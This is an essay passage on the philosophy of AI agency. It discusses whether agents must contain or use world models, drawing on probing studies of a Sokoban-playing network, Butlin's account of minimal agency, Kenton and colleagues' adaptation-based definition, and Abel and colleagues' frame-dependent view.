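An observer may be able to decode a model from a system that never uses it. Even a system that does use a model may not need it. Brooks anticipated the point about decoding in *Intelligence without Representation*. He conceded that, with a suitable mapping from his whole system to another domain, one could define a representation encoded by the system's numbers and connections, but he was not happy to call it a representation. His caution was reasonable, because a complicated enough mapping can supply the information itself, as it would if someone mapped the pebbles on a beach to the moves of a chess game.

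Both studies guard against the possibility that the model comes from the method used to find it rather than from the agent. Richens and colleagues use the same recovery program for every agent and environment that meets their assumptions. The program learns about the environment only through the agent's choices, so the probabilities it recovers must come from the agent. Bush and colleagues kept their probes simple and compared them with probes that read the board. Even so, Richens and colleagues point out that with probes it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe, or both together.

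Showing that a system uses a model takes more than decoding. If the designers built the model as a separate part, they can count how often the system runs it. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner, RP1, that runs its model nine times per decision, while the strongest competing method ran its model 9,000 times. The Sokoban network has no separate model, so Bush and colleagues had to change its internal state and observe the effect on its moves.

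The theorem shows that a sufficiently general agent must contain a model that an observer could decode, but not that the agent must use it. In the Sokoban experiments, one network does use its plans, though other good players may not need them. A practical argument connects these results. By Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no real agent could store a separate answer for each. It has to compute its answers from something much smaller, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. Like Ginsberg's argument against universal plans, this one is weaker if a real agent faces only a small and orderly part of the possibilities, because a simpler rule may then be enough.

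### Agents that learn, and agents that have stopped learning

A trained policy may or may not contain a world model, so a definition of agency that requires one cannot be applied to the policy until someone has examined its internals. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin assumes that agency takes various forms and argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form. Those that use a model of the environment to search through possible futures can do something more, which he thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons. On this view, a system without a model can still be an agent of a more limited kind.

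The Sokoban network is hard to place in this scheme. Its designers gave it no model to search with, so it appears to be a minimal agent. But if it forms plans and rejects bad ones, it has much of what Butlin's more demanding category requires. The label "model-free" is therefore not enough to tell which kind of agent a system is.

*Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, without mentioning beliefs or models, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created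 it is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Engineers usually freeze a network once training ends. If the command to go left in Sokoban then started moving the player right, the frozen network would presumably keep making the wrong moves until retrained. By this standard, the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces is generally not. So a network that plans can fail to be an agent for reasons unrelated to whether it has representations.

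This definition requires only adaptation, but systems that adapt widely and well may still need a world model. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier proof, by Richens and Everitt, that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A system that copes with only one or two kinds of change could meet the definition, but the proof would not cover it.

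Whoever judges whether a system is an agent decides whether to count its designers or training process as part of it. David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that every measurement of agency depends on choices like this. They start from conditions much like those of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and add that an agent must adapt. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a frame of reference, which includes where the system's boundary is drawn and what counts as a goal. They do not offer a test for telling agents from non-agents.

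Their argument fits cases such as Pengi's markers and the token in the gripper, but it does not make every answer equally good. Once someone has drawn the boundary around the thermostat on the wall, whether the thermostat would respond differently to a heater that cools is a matter of fact, which anyone can test by rewiring the heater.
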